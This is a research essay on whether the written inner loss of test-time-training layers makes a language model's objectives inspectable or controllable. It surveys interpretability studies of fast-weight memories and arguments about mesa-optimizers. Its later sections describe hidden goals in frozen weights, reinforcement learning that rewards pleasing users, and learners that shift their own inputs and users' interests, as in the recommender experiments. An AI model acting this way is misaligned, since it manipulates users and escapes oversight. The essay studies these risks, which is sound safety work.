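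This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' result. They asked whether a network can learn to use ascent, while Hu asked whether a network that has learned to use descent still works with ascent without further training. The symmetry result predicts the same contrast for a dot-product layer. Reversing the updates changes nothing if the weights that read the output are reversed too, but in a finished model those weights are fixed.

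The rows without the prediction are the most direct evidence on whether the layer pursues its loss. Hu removed the subtraction of the memory's current answer, which lets a squared-error memory correct itself, and kept the rest of the update. Perplexity rose by about 3% in both models, and restoring the update's original strength hardly changed the result. The removal did little harm or even helped at the start of a window, and the harm generally grew towards the end, which fits an effect that builds up as the memory fills.

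### The squared error that almost isn't one

The small effect has a partial explanation in the code. Before comparing the small model's answer with the target, TTT-Linear normalizes the answer, so that its numbers average zero and have a fixed spread. It then multiplies each number by a learned gain. If $y$ is the result and $v'$ is the target (the value minus the key, because a shortcut adds the key back later), the loss is

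$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|y - v'\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\|y\|^2 - y \cdot v' + \tfrac{1}{2}\|v'\|^2$$

At the start of training, every gain is 1, so normalization gives $y$ practically the same length whatever the fast weights are. This makes the first term practically constant. The last term doesn't depend on the fast weights, so only the dot product in the middle can affect the update. The loss in the code is a squared error, but the layer initially behaves as if the loss were a dot product with a normalized answer.

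The outer loop can restore the missing part by learning different gains for different numbers. Hu measured how far it had done so in three trained models, the two in the table and a TTT-MLP model. On average, the part of the gradient that comes from the memory's prediction was 25% to 32% as large as the whole gradient. Training therefore also determines how much the memory subtracts its own answer, although this seems fixed by the formula.

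Even without this part, the memory can still correct the direction of its answers, so the update isn't a plain running sum. Normalization fixes the length of the answer, so the remaining loss is lowest when the answer points as nearly as possible in the target's direction, and the gradient shrinks as the answer approaches that point. Hu therefore warns against treating the 3% as the total value of error correction.

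The study has other limits. *War and Peace* is a single text, and it may have been in the models' training data. Hu didn't test whether the memory can replace an outdated fact with a new one, which is where error correction should matter most. Hu also didn't measure perplexity for altered versions of TTT-MLP. The change removed a learned constant along with the prediction, so their effects can't be separated.

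### How much correction is worth when networks can adapt

Training a network from scratch with a different update shows more clearly what the update contributes, because the rest of the network can adapt. Sun and colleagues started with a layer identical to linear attention and added their improvements one at a time, retraining after each. Adding normalization and a shortcut to the small model lowered perplexity from 15.27 to 14.05. Switching from a single batch of 2,048 tokens to mini-batches of 16 lowered it further to 12.35, the largest improvement.

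Both versions use gradient descent on the same loss, but an update can depend on what earlier tokens stored only in the mini-batch version. The largest improvement therefore came from letting the memory's contents influence its next update, as one would expect if reducing the loss were useful.

The size of the improvement depends on the rest of the network. In the finished design, which also has learned step sizes and short convolutions that mix neighbouring tokens, going from one batch to mini-batches of 16 lowered perplexity by only about half a point. Other parts of the network apparently provide some of the same benefit as the feedback.

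In *Modular TTT*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained language models that differed only in the inner loss. Each used a matrix as the small model and updated it every 256 tokens. The squared error and the dot product performed almost equally well, although only the squared error's update subtracts the small model's own answer from the target. At 160 million parameters, the final prediction loss was 3.0380 with the squared error and 3.0383 with the dot product. At 410 million, it was 2.7949 with the squared error and 2.7938 with the dot product.

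Removing forgetting mattered far more, raising the prediction loss to about 3.20 under either inner loss. Forgetting gives a dot-product memory another way to remove old entries, which may be why it can work without correction. With 256 tokens per update, the squared-error memory also corrects itself less often than in Sun and colleagues' design.

The choice of loss still matters in Tang and colleagues' results. With the absolute error, whose gradient ignores the size of each mistake, the prediction loss was 3.27. They explain that the loss affects the memory only through its gradient, and that the layer never uses the loss's value. Two losses that look very different to a reviewer can therefore produce equally useful updates, while two that look similar, such as the squared and absolute errors, may not.

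### Is the loss a goal?

In the experiments, performance depends heavily on the updates taking place. This would be true of any layer that carries information forward, including a running sum whose code has no loss, so it doesn't show whether the layer pursues a goal. The dependence does mean that the fast weights are worth monitoring, since the network relies on what they hold.

Performance in a finished model also depends heavily on the direction of the updates. A finished network with plain linear attention would probably fail too if each addition to its memory became a subtraction, so this dependence isn't evidence of a goal either. It does mean that engineers can't simply change the inner loss of a released model. If they edit that line of code because reviewers object to the loss, the network may stop working until the company retrains it.

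Whether the layer has to reduce its loss depends on the design. A dot-product layer that meets the conditions of Hu's result doesn't have to, because the outer loop can obtain exactly the same behaviour from the opposite loss. The loss therefore can't explain why the layer behaves as it does. The case for a goal is stronger in a squared-error layer, which measures how far its answer is from the target, moves closer, and will do so again if something disturbs the memory. TTT-Linear does have this tendency, but removing its most obvious part made results only 3% worse on the one text Hu tried. The case is strongest for MesaNet, which keeps solving until it is near the minimum and performs worse when it stops too early. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Hu tested Gated DeltaNet or Kimi Delta Attention, the layers closest to those in the largest released models. Both layers apply the squared-error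 correction at every token, so the results for LaCT may not carry over to them.

The inner loop of a TTT layer was classified earlier as an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition because it searches through possible weights. For a dot-product memory made of one matrix, that label seems to fit only in name, because the layer adds a product to a sum and never compares one set of weights with another.

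If nothing in the layer works to lower the loss, that is partly good for safety, because there is less reason to fear that the layer will pursue a badly chosen loss too effectively. But the designers' choice of loss then also has less influence on what the network does. The outer loop has most of that influence, since it trains the projections, the gains and the weights that read the memory, all to predict the next token.

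If a layer amounts to linear attention, that also weakens one argument for building an optimizer into the architecture. The argument is that a network with a good built-in optimizer would have less to gain from developing a hidden one. This can work only if the built-in part does the kind of optimization the network needs. Linear attention gives the network a memory, but if a task rewards searching among plans, the network would still gain by learning to search elsewhere in its weights.

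## Is a written objective easier to inspect than one found inside a trained model?

The argument for writing an objective down depends partly on how hard it is to find one that a model learned in training. An inspector has to guess the objective, work out what traces it would leave in the network, and then look for them. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* is a useful test case because it did all of this and then wrote the objective it had found into a layer.

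### Finding an objective that nobody wrote

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* studies transformers trained to predict the next item in artificial sequences. Each item, called an observation, is a list of numbers. In the simplest task, each observation is the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus a little noise. Each sequence uses a newly drawn matrix, so a network can't memorize one and has to infer it from the earlier observations.

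They suspected that a trained transformer fits a small linear model, $\Phi$, to the sequence as it reads, by taking gradient steps on

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\| s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \|^2$$

where $s_t$ is the observation at position $t$. The network would then predict $\Phi s_t$ as the next observation. Neither the loss nor $\Phi$ appears in the code. If $\Phi$ exists at all, it exists only in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while reading.

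The researchers first worked out how a transformer could do this. As in Sun and colleagues' equivalence, one gradient step from $\Phi = 0$ gives the running sum of linear attention, here with each observation as a key and the next observation as its value. A single linear attention layer can therefore take the step, but only if each token carries both its own observation and the previous one. To look for this pairing, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple decoders that estimate a chosen quantity as a weighted sum of the activations. The probes recovered the previous observation almost perfectly from the first layer's output.

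Next the researchers gave ready-made pairs to networks made only of linear attention. A network with one layer matched one gradient step almost exactly, in its predictions and in the pattern of its weights. In networks with several layers, they could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with 16 and lose almost no accuracy, but they found the resulting formula hard to interpret as optimization.

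They therefore used probes again. They used one probe to decode the next observation, and it did better in later layers. This is weak evidence, because any network that improves its prediction from layer to layer would give the same result. They used another to decode the current observation multiplied by a particular inverse matrix. With that product, a single gradient step would reach the minimum of a regularized version of the loss. This probe also did better in later layers. The result is stronger evidence, because a network is unlikely to compute that product unless it is doing something like least squares.

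Standard transformers with softmax attention gave similar results. A seven-layer transformer's error fell along the sequence almost exactly as the error from seven steps of the proposed algorithm did. The researchers had tuned the algorithm for its own best performance, not to imitate the transformer.

Knowing the objective also helped explain a mistake. When the researchers gave the trained networks questions and answers in the order $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$, the error rose briefly before it fell. The networks pair every two neighbours, so they learn not only that $x_1$ leads to $y_1$ but also the meaningless link from $y_1$ to $x_2$. Training one extra token to separate the pairs improved the results considerably. Safety researchers hope that knowing a network's objective will help in this way.

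The conditions were unusually favourable, though. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew in advance that least squares was a good way to solve the task and could test for it directly. They acknowledge that their sequences are far from language, because they are continuous numbers and lack its deep hierarchical structure. Nobody has such an obvious candidate objective to test for in a large language model, and ruling one out would leave all the others open.

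### Writing the objective into a layer

If transformers need many layers to approximate least squares, a layer that solves the problem exactly should do better. The researchers built one, the mesa-layer, whose memory at each token is

$$\hat{\Phi}_t = \arg\min_\Phi \; \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{t'=1}^{t} \| v_{t'} - \Phi k_{t'} \|^2 + \frac{\|\Phi\|^2}{2\lambda} = \Big( \sum_{t'=1}^{t} v_{t'} k_{t'}^\top \Big) \Big( \sum_{t'=1}^{t} k_{t'} k_{t'}^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I \Big)^{-1}$$

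The first term is the error over all the key-value pairs so far, and the second penalizes large weights, with a strength that depends on a learned number, $\lambda$. A network with one softmax attention layer and one mesa-layer beat every other model in the study, including the seven-layer transformers.

The researchers write that this formula gives keys, values and queries a "precise, interpretable role", the same role they have in a TTT layer. They also argue that replacing a chain of layers with one explicit optimization problem makes a network more interpretable.

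The claim is right about the layer's procedure. Anyone who has the keys, the values and $\lambda$ can calculate what the memory holds, without knowing a step size or the order of the writes. For example, suppose a text writes the values (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the key (1, 0), and $\lambda$ is 1. In either order, the memory returns the sum of the values, (1, 1), divided by 2 + 1, which is (0.33, 0.33). Under the delta rule, the result would depend on which value came last.

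But the formula shows only a vector's role, not what the vector represents. In the artificial sequences, the researchers knew that a useful key and value would be two consecutive observations. In a language model, learned projections determine what the keys and values represent.

MesaNet, the language model built from a later version of this layer, has the same limitation. All of its heads use one formula, yet von Oswald and colleagues report that the objectives "differ widely across heads and layers". They base this on the condition number of each head's problem, which is high when the keys are much more concentrated in some directions than others. Suppose a head has received the key (1, 0) nine times and (0, 1) once. The sum of $k k^\top$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, a penalty of 1 raises these to 10 and 2, and the condition number is 5. If the head had received (1, 0) 99 times instead,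 the condition number would be 50.

Each layer has roughly one or two heads whose condition number keeps growing as the text gets longer, and these heads often forget almost nothing. An inspector can therefore use quantities in the formula to identify the heads that keep long records, without training a probe. Getting the same information about a hidden objective in a standard transformer takes more work.

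The paper's main text doesn't decode what any head's keys and values stand for. Von Oswald and colleagues also connect their layer to Hubinger and colleagues' work on mesa-optimization, and note that training on next-token prediction produces the objectives but not the optimizers. So someone inspecting MesaNet already knows the form of each objective, which took the earlier researchers a whole study to establish, but still has to find out what each one is about.

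### Four things an inspector might want to know

"Inspecting the objective" of a TTT layer can mean several different things, and the written loss helps with some more than others.

| Question | What the code and a run provide | What still needs interpretability research |
|---|---|---|
| What form does the loss have? | The formula, and its value and gradient for each token, layer and head | Whether other parts of the layer change its effect |
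| What do the keys and values mean? | The learned projections, and the vectors they produce | Which features of the text those vectors represent |
| What do the fast weights hold at a given moment? | The weights, and their answer to any chosen key | Which facts or instructions those answers correspond to |
| How do later layers use the output? | The output itself | Almost everything |

The most distinctive benefit of a written objective is that inspectors can read its loss as the model runs. A network with 12 layers of 12 heads, like Sun and colleagues' smallest, produces 294,912 loss values and as many gradients for a text of 2,048 tokens. An inspector can get them without guessing an objective or training a probe. The loss values show when and where the memory receives input it doesn't already predict, which could help the inspector decide where to look.

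In the phone-book example, a large gradient at someone's number would show that the memory didn't already return that value for that key, but not that the key represented a name. For a matrix memory with a dot-product loss, the gradient shows even less, because it doesn't depend on what the memory holds. The formula can also mislead. Hu found that the released TTT-Linear models didn't behave as the simple squared error in their code would suggest.

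### Decoding what a layer writes

To learn what the vectors mean, researchers have adapted tools built for ordinary transformers, including the sparse autoencoder. This network learns a dictionary of patterns and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. The patterns are normally vectors, but a delta-rule layer writes a matrix to its memory. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) therefore trained autoencoders whose patterns are products of two vectors, which gives them the same shape as a single write. The main experiments used Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight language model.

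To test the patterns, Young replaced the layer's own write with a pattern wherever that pattern was active. In 92.4% of 4,851 cases, this changed the model's next-word probabilities less than deleting the write did. Deletion typically changed the probabilities 2.7 times as much as replacement in layer 9, but only about 1.4 times as much in layers 1 and 17, so the patterns captured a smaller part of what the write did in those two layers.

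Some patterns have a recognizable use. One is active at punctuation next to the numbers in a list, and another at pieces of proper nouns that the text has just introduced. Young also derived a formula for how much a small write raises the score of a particular word later on:

$$\Delta \ell \approx G \,(w \cdot q)\,(v \cdot u)$$

Here $G$ is the share of the write that survives forgetting, $w \cdot q$ measures how well the write's key matches the later query, and $v \cdot u$ measures how strongly the write's value points towards the word. Across eight patterns, the formula accounted for a median of 98% of the variation in the measured effects.

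Editing the memory also worked, within limits. Young wrote a chosen direction into three consecutive memory states, at three times the strength of a normal write, to make the model use words it had ranked between 100th and 1,000th. The chosen word then appeared in every continuation, up from a third. With a single write, the formula predicted the direction of the effect in 84.6% of trials but predicted its size poorly.

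The method is hard to rely on for safety. In a model with 4 billion parameters, substitution beat deletion only 48% of the time, no better than chance, even though the autoencoder reconstructed the memory more accurately than in the small model. When Young repeated the training from different random starting points, fewer than 1% of the patterns matched across runs. Two inspectors following the same procedure would therefore produce different dictionaries, and neither could assume that content was absent because their dictionary had no pattern for it.

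This method requires knowing the update rule but doesn't use the inner loss. Substitution worked nearly as well in Mamba-2, beating deletion in 88.1% of cases, even though Mamba-2 has no delta-rule correction. The simple shape of each write helps an inspector here, and a layer can have that shape without anyone framing it as learning. Young didn't test TTT layers. The formula also assumes that the memory is a matrix, so it wouldn't carry over directly to TTT-MLP.

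### Reading the memory at a given moment

Understanding every write would not be enough to interpret the memory, because the memory adds them all together. In the mesa-layer example, two writes of (0.5, 0.5) to the key (1, 0) would leave the same memory as the writes of (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no method could tell from the memory alone which pair was written. An inspector can query the memory with a key, but values stored under overlapping keys mix into the result, as *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) points out.

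In *Constant-Memory Recall*, Larson (2026) tested whether a decoder can recover stored values from a small DeltaNet model with about 14 million parameters. The model read 32 new pairings of words and then had to complete one of them. It chose the right word out of the 32 99.95% of the time. Erasing the first of its two memories reduced accuracy to roughly chance or below, so recall depended on that memory.

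Larson then trained linear probes to recover the correct value from what the memories returned for a query. The probes' outputs had an average similarity of 0.12 to 0.17 with the correct vector, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with about 0.1 for a shuffled control. A probe on the activations just before the model's output reached 0.89. The model could use the stored information, but these probes could recover it accurately only after the rest of the network had processed it. Larson cautions that other linear decoders might succeed and that the failure doesn't show that the storage is nonlinear. Still, the result suggests that training a memory to return values may not make those values readable to people.

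### What later layers do with the output

The rest of the network can also use a memory in surprising ways. Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 read a text, then erased either its fast weights or its attention cache (the keys and values that attention stores for each token) before asking a question. They did the same with Falcon-H1, which combines attention with Mamba.

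With only the recurrent memory left, both models scored zero at returning the value for a given key, even from a short list. A reader of Gated DeltaNet's loss would expect it to look things up, because it takes a squared-error step that binds keys to values. With only the attention cache, the models kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy on retrieval tasks. The recurrent memory mattered for following instructions given earlier in the text, such as to answer only in French. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy at this with only the recurrent memory, and about 1% with only the attention cache. With only the cache, the model could still name the language it was supposed to use, but it answered in English.

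Erasing one memory puts a model in a state it never normally enters, which could explain part of the collapse. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the attention cache from one text with the recurrent memory from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer took its facts from the first text and its language from the second.

For safety, how such a model divides work between its attention cache and its other memory matters more than the formula of the loss. An inspector could find an instruction in the attention cache and still not know whether the model would follow it, because the part that controls behaviour is in the other memory, which is harder to read. Nothing in a key-value binding loss suggests that this memory controls language or persona.

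The way training uses the memory may explain the mismatch. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports that linear-attention models can learn to retrieve a number of associations roughly proportional to their memory size when trained directly on that task. Ordinary language-model training doesn't reliably develop this ability. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) finds that Qwen3.5's recurrent layers contribute more to general language modelling, while its attention layers contribute more to answering questions by retrieval.

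*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) shows that recurrent memories can nevertheless support some retrieval. The researchers gave seven hybrid models a text stating that a ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, and asked where the ball was. They replaced the memories of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer with memories from a text where Alice was in the kitchen. This raised the odds of "kitchen" relative to "garden" in four of the seven models, by a factor of 2.7 in the model with the largest effect. Swapping the locations of two people unrelated to the question changed the odds in that model by a factor of only 1.06.

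In normal operation, the edit changed the model's output probabilities but not its first choice, which is compatible with the zero scores Afendulev and colleagues found. Most of these memories are Mamba-2 layers, which add entries without correcting errors, so delta-rule layers may behave differently.

Kale and colleagues could not tell from the type of layer which models would read their memories this way. One 9-billion-parameter model did, but the 12-billion-parameter model NVIDIA derived it from did not. In the model with the largest effect, the memory worked for places but not for numbers. An inspector would therefore have to test each model and each kind of content separately.

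### Compared with an attention cache

An attention cache has no written loss, but in some ways it is easier to inspect than the matrix used by linear attention. The cache stores each token's entry separately, while linear attention merges the entries into one matrix, as *DeltaLog* (2026) explains. With keys and values of 64 numbers each, a cache for 2,048 tokens holds 262,144 numbers per head and the matrix holds 4,096, but an inspector knows which position each cache entry came from.

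Researchers can use those positions to run precise experiments. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studies models that work out intermediate results while processing filler dots. Copying the cache entries for all the dots from one problem into another moved the first problem's answer up 70 places in the model's ranking of possible answers. Copying only the 12 positions where the researchers could often decode a particular intermediate value moved it up 65 places, and copying the other 41 positions moved it up 12 places. Nobody can isolate a position this way in a matrix memory after the writes have merged.

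A cache also lets researchers change keys and values separately. In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026), replacing only the values replaced the knowledge in the models' answers. Replacing only the keys left the content in place but made it harder to retrieve, with factual accuracy around 30% to 40%.

Someone inspecting a delta-rule layer can recover some of this information by recording every write while the model runs. *DeltaTrace* (2026) describes a way to estimate how much each earlier token contributed to a Gated DeltaNet model's output by tracing the contribution back through all the memory updates in between. This requires observing the model as it reads the text, so someone who has only the final fast weights can't do it.

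### Compared with memory stored as text

Memory stored as text, such as notes that an AI agent saves and later rereads, is the easiest kind to inspect. An inspector can read it without a probe, search it for a particular fact and correct a sentence. Inspectors can do none of this with fast weights today, whatever loss produced them.

Text also has weaknesses. The filler dots show that a model can hold intermediate results in its cache while the visible text is meaningless. Even readable notes don't show how the model uses them. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) examines the internal mechanisms of models that read stored facts as text. In an 8-billion-parameter model, transplanting one group of central activations between unrelated examples changed the top prediction in 110 of 200 cases. It did so in none of 200 cases at 4 billion parameters and in 10 of 200 at 14 billion. A mechanism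 that matters at one model size may therefore not matter at another, even when both models read the same notes.

A text record can also counteract changes to hidden memory. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) transplants a model's internal record of where objects are from one story into another. When the text contained enough information to work out the locations and the model reasoned through it, the model rebuilt the original record, undoing the edit. This helps if the hidden memory is wrong and the text is right, but removing something dangerous from the fast weights may not last if the model can reconstruct it from the text.

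## Does a narrow, fixed loss in a layer limit what the whole model does?

Suppose engineers built a TTT layer with a target that training can't redefine, and researchers learned to read everything in its memory. The safety argument would still have to show that these properties of the layer limit what the whole model does, because the whole network answers users and carries out tasks.

### The argument as premises

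A defender of written losses could set out that step as follows:

1. While the network is in use, the only explicit optimization in it is the inner loop, which adjusts the fast weights.
2. The inner loss refers to features of tokens (their keys and values), not to outcomes in the world.
3. So this optimization can't pursue outcomes in the world.
4. So the model doesn't pursue outcomes in the world either.

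The argument holds as far as line 3 for a layer like TTT-Linear. The inner gradient contains the key, the value and the memory's current answer, but no term for what the network will write next or how a user will react. Suppose the memory holds a wrong phone number, and a business would profit if users called it. The inner loop moves the answer toward the value it receives, as it would for any other number, because the profit isn't part of the gradient.

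What the optimization adjusts also matters. In the planning network that Hubinger and colleagues mention, each step of the built-in gradient descent changes a plan, so lowering the loss changes which actions the network chooses. A step in a TTT layer changes only what the memory will return.

Line 4 doesn't follow, because line 1 covers only optimization that somebody wrote into the code, and the concern about mesa-optimizers is with optimization that nobody wrote. The transformers in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* had no least-squares loss in their code, but their predictions were much like those of a procedure that minimizes one. A network with TTT layers also has frozen weights, which could contain a goal or a search procedure that isn't part of the inner loss.

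A TTT layer places few limits on what the rest of the network does with its output. Sun and colleagues gave TTT layers the same interface as attention and recurrent layers, so engineers can put them into any larger architecture. The frozen weights above the layer determine how the network uses that output.

For example, suppose a shopper mentions a budget of $100 and the layer stores it. One network uses the number to recommend the cheapest suitable product, and another uses it to recommend the most expensive one the shopper can afford. If the two networks differ only in the layers above their last TTT layer, every key, value, gradient and inner loss is identical in both until they reply, so an inspector could not use these numbers to tell which network was which.

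A search procedure could use the memory too. A network that had learned to compare plans could store its estimate of how each plan would turn out and retrieve those estimates several tokens later. The inner loop would store them the same way it would store a phone number. A memory that reconstructs well is useful for any plan that depends on remembering things, whether good or bad.

A defender of the argument would also have to show that the frozen weights contain no harmful goal and no search for ways to achieve one. The inner loss is not evidence of this, so the defender would have to study the frozen weights or the training that produced them.

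### What the outer loop selects for

The relation between the two loops shows why the inner loss is silent about the frozen weights. If $\theta$ stands for everything the outer loop learns, training looks for

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t L_t\big(\theta, W_t(\theta)\big)\Big], \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\, \nabla_W\, \ell_\theta(W_{t-1}; x_t)$$

Here $L_t$ is the outer loss at token $t$, usually the error in predicting the next token, and $\ell_\theta$ is the inner loss. The inner loss appears only in the formula on the right, where it determines how the layer changes its memory. The outer loss determines the network's final $\theta$, including the projections inside $\ell_\theta$.

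Companies usually follow next-token training with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores highly. This replaces $L_t$ with a measure of results, such as whether a program runs or a person prefers the answer. The whole network now learns from outcomes in the world, although the inner loss, the formula on the right, is unchanged and still compares two lists of numbers.

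Reinforcement learning can also change what those numbers represent. Suppose one direction in a token's vector holds the network's estimate of whether the user will approve of its answer. If storing that estimate increases reward, training can make it part of the value. The inner loop then trains the memory to reproduce it.

Even then, the inner loop changes only the memory and treats the estimate as fixed, so it can lower its loss only by storing the estimate more accurately, not by making the user approve. The narrow form of the loss provides this protection, but only within the inner loop. Later layers can use an accurate memory of what pleases a user to produce the replies most likely to please, and reinforcement learning may reward this.

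### The 2023 exchange about the mesa-layer

When the mesa-layer paper came out in 2023, commenters on an online forum disagreed about whether engineering the layer would give control over the whole network. One welcomed the layer because it is better to understand mesa-optimization and engineer it than to "have it mysteriously emerge". Another called this a good point but didn't expect such layers to "give you much control over what the network ends up optimizing for", though this commenter didn't fully understand the layers yet and said the first might be right. Someone in the thread asked whether there was any specific reason to think that modifying the layers would control high-level behaviour, or only a hunch.

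Another commenter in the thread, who had only skimmed the paper, made a more modest case for the research. The commenter said that identifying a system's ultimate goal was far too difficult for the field at that time, but that understanding how models learn from their context was surely part of the puzzle. The commenter imagined a technique that eliminates power-seeking behaviour by removing the influence of certain training examples. Such a technique might fail on a model that builds its own training set while reading, unless researchers could edit that set directly.

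TTT layers make this idea more concrete, because their internal training set is the list of keys and values. How easily an example can be removed depends on the loss. In a dot-product memory without forgetting, an engineer can subtract the product the example added. In a squared-error memory, later writes depend on earlier ones. In the two-number example with a step size of 0.5, writing the values (0, 1) and then (1, 0) left the answer (0.5, 0.25). Without the first write, the answer would have been (0.5, 0). Subtracting what the first write added gives (0.5, −0.25) instead, because the second write had already erased half of it. To remove an example properly from a squared-error memory, an engineer has to rerun the later updates without it.

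The editor would also have to know which examples to remove, and the frozen weights could produce the same behaviour without them. Still, the optimist has a point that engineers can understand and edit a memory they built in ways that would be hard with a learned one. The sceptic has the better argument about control over the network's goals, because a network can pursue very different goals with the same memory.

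### What an update rule reduces and what a system pursues

The sceptic's point is an instance of a more general distinction Hubinger and colleagues draw between what a system is optimized to do, which they call its purpose, and what it optimizes for, which they call its goal. A system can have a purpose without having a goal. They also point out that the base objective helps select a network's weights, but once training ends, the network's output no longer depends on that objective.

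Unlike an ordinary training loss, an inner loss still changes the network after training, which makes it more relevant to behaviour during use. But it changes a memory, and the network's goal, if it has one, may be somewhere else.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed experimentally that an outer loop can change what a learner does without changing its loss. They studied whether learners make their own future inputs easier to predict. A news recommender, for instance, could predict clicks more accurately by modeling its readers better, or by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

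Their simplest test is a prediction task with two random targets that both average zero, so the intended answer is always (0, 0). But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the other target stops varying on the next step. Suppose both targets normally have a variance of 1. Always predicting (0, 0) gives an average total squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for that one target adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the other target's error of 1, so the average total falls to about 1.25. If a learner takes gradient steps on its current error, those gradients don't reflect the reduction, because it comes one step later.

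Ordinary gradient descent passed the test by staying near (0, 0). Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. It periodically replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the step size. The loss stayed the same, but many learners now moved to the prediction that made the future easier. The outer loop compared learners over longer periods, so it selected those that happened to benefit from influencing their inputs.

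They found similar effects in a simulated recommendation system, where the outer loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. As one remedy, they moved learners between copies of the environment so that a learner wouldn't benefit from its own changes. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommendation system. In another test, agents had a reason to cooperate with their future selves, although their designers had set them to maximise only immediate reward. Some agents learned to cooperate anyway, so a short-sighted objective did not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

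These results carry over to TTT layers only in part. Population-based training copies whole learners, while the outer loop of a TTT network adjusts weights by gradients. In next-token training, the text is also fixed in advance, so the network's predictions can't change the tokens that follow. In reinforcement learning, the network's later inputs include its own output and the responses to it. Influencing those inputs can increase reward, so the outer loop can reinforce that behavior even while the inner loss stays as its designers wrote it.

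In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Steven Byrnes discusses a system whose written objective has far more influence than a layer's loss. He expects a future AI that learns as the brain does to have a reward function in its source code, where programmers "can put whatever they want". He thinks the wrong code would make the AI callously indifferent to people, and that nobody yet knows the right code. So even a written objective that drives all of a system's learning doesn't guarantee that the system will be safe.

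Byrnes does think written objectives matter. He traces all human desires, directly or indirectly, to a reward function in the brain, and he notes that MuZero, a game-playing program, would produce random outputs forever if its reward were always zero. TTT networks behave differently when engineers switch off their inner loss. Freezing the fast weights made Hu's models much worse at prediction, but the models kept everything they had learned in the weights that were already frozen. By Byrnes's reasoning, the outer loop's objectives deserve the most scrutiny in such a network.

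Some arguments also weigh against the emphasis on hidden goals. Byrnes himself argues that language models get most of their abilities by imitating people, which arguably helps alignment in ways that reinforcement learning wouldn't. Some researchers go further and argue that an advanced learner trained to imitate a human has a safe target, so anyone who predicts disaster has to make every step of the story plausible. If they are right, a TTT network that only imitates people may be fairly safe, but this would be because of the outer objective, and the same reasoning would apply to a transformer with no inner loss.

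Others doubt that search is the right thing to look for. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't know whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. People do most things from habit and still pursue some aims deliberately. If a network can act harmfully without explicit search, line 1 of the defender's argument is even less reassuring, because proving that the inner loop is the network's only optimizer wouldn't rule out harm.

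### One loss, a different memory for every text

Even within the layer, a fixed loss doesn't fix behaviour. The loss is only part of what determines the fast weights, and the text supplies the training data. After $T$ tokens, the fast weights are

$$W_T = F_\theta(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T)$$

where $F_\theta$ stands for the whole series of updates. Designers and the outer loop settle $F_\theta$ before release. Whoever writes the text chooses everything inside the brackets. Sun and colleagues point out that the layer trains a different sequence of weights for every input, and that it remembers inputs that produce large gradients. A user can therefore affect what the memory stores by writing something it doesn't already predict.

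The order of the text also affects the answer. In the two-number example, writing the two values in reverse order gives (0.25, 0.5) instead of (0.5, 0.25), even though the loss and projections are the same.

Different memories can produce visibly different behaviour. Afendulev and colleagues changed the language of a model's answers by swapping its recurrent memory, without changing the update rule or any frozen weight. A reviewer could not have predicted from the loss whether the model would answer in English or French.

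Transformers also depend on context, since their attention caches differ from text to text, so context dependence is not a special danger of TTT layers. It does mean that testers can only sample a model's possible behaviour. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{46}$ possible ten-token texts, and each could leave different fast weights.

### Safety work that assumes frozen weights

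Knoche (2026) argues in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that much of today's safety work depends on weights staying the same after release. Developers train a model to behave well, and red teams look for failures by trying to provoke harmful behaviour before anyone uses it. If the model then learns by changing its weights, its behaviour can drift in ways that are hard to predict or monitor. Knoche adds that guaranteeing safety for every input is already hard with a fixed function, and that verification has no clear stopping point when the function changes itself.

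Knoche is also concerned that learning may change a model's concepts. Suppose developers train a model to refuse requests that involve deception. If later learning changes what the model classifies as deception, the same request may no longer trigger the refusal, even if nobody has altered the refusal itself. Developers might therefore have to rely more on monitoring models during use, limiting what the learning process can change, and investigating incidents.

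*Titans* and *Nested Learning* are Knoche's main examples of this kind of learning, so the concern applies to close relatives of TTT layers. But for a layer that resets after each text, the assumption of frozen weights still holds in an important sense. The outer-loop weights and the update rule don't change, so the same text always produces the same fast weights, apart from small rounding differences. The whole network, including the inner loop, is still a fixed function from texts to outputs. Red teams can test that function before release with the inner loop running, as they would any other language model.

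The most important question is therefore whether the changes last. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) identifies persistence as the key distinction for learning during use.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning after release is the loss of certification, because benchmark reports, red-team reviews and outside approvals all refer to one specific set of weights. Ordinary TTT layers avoid this problem because the released file stays the same. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the updates in TTT layers and Titans as separable from the base model's static weights. An operator who distrusts the memory can delete it and return to the model that reviewers tested.

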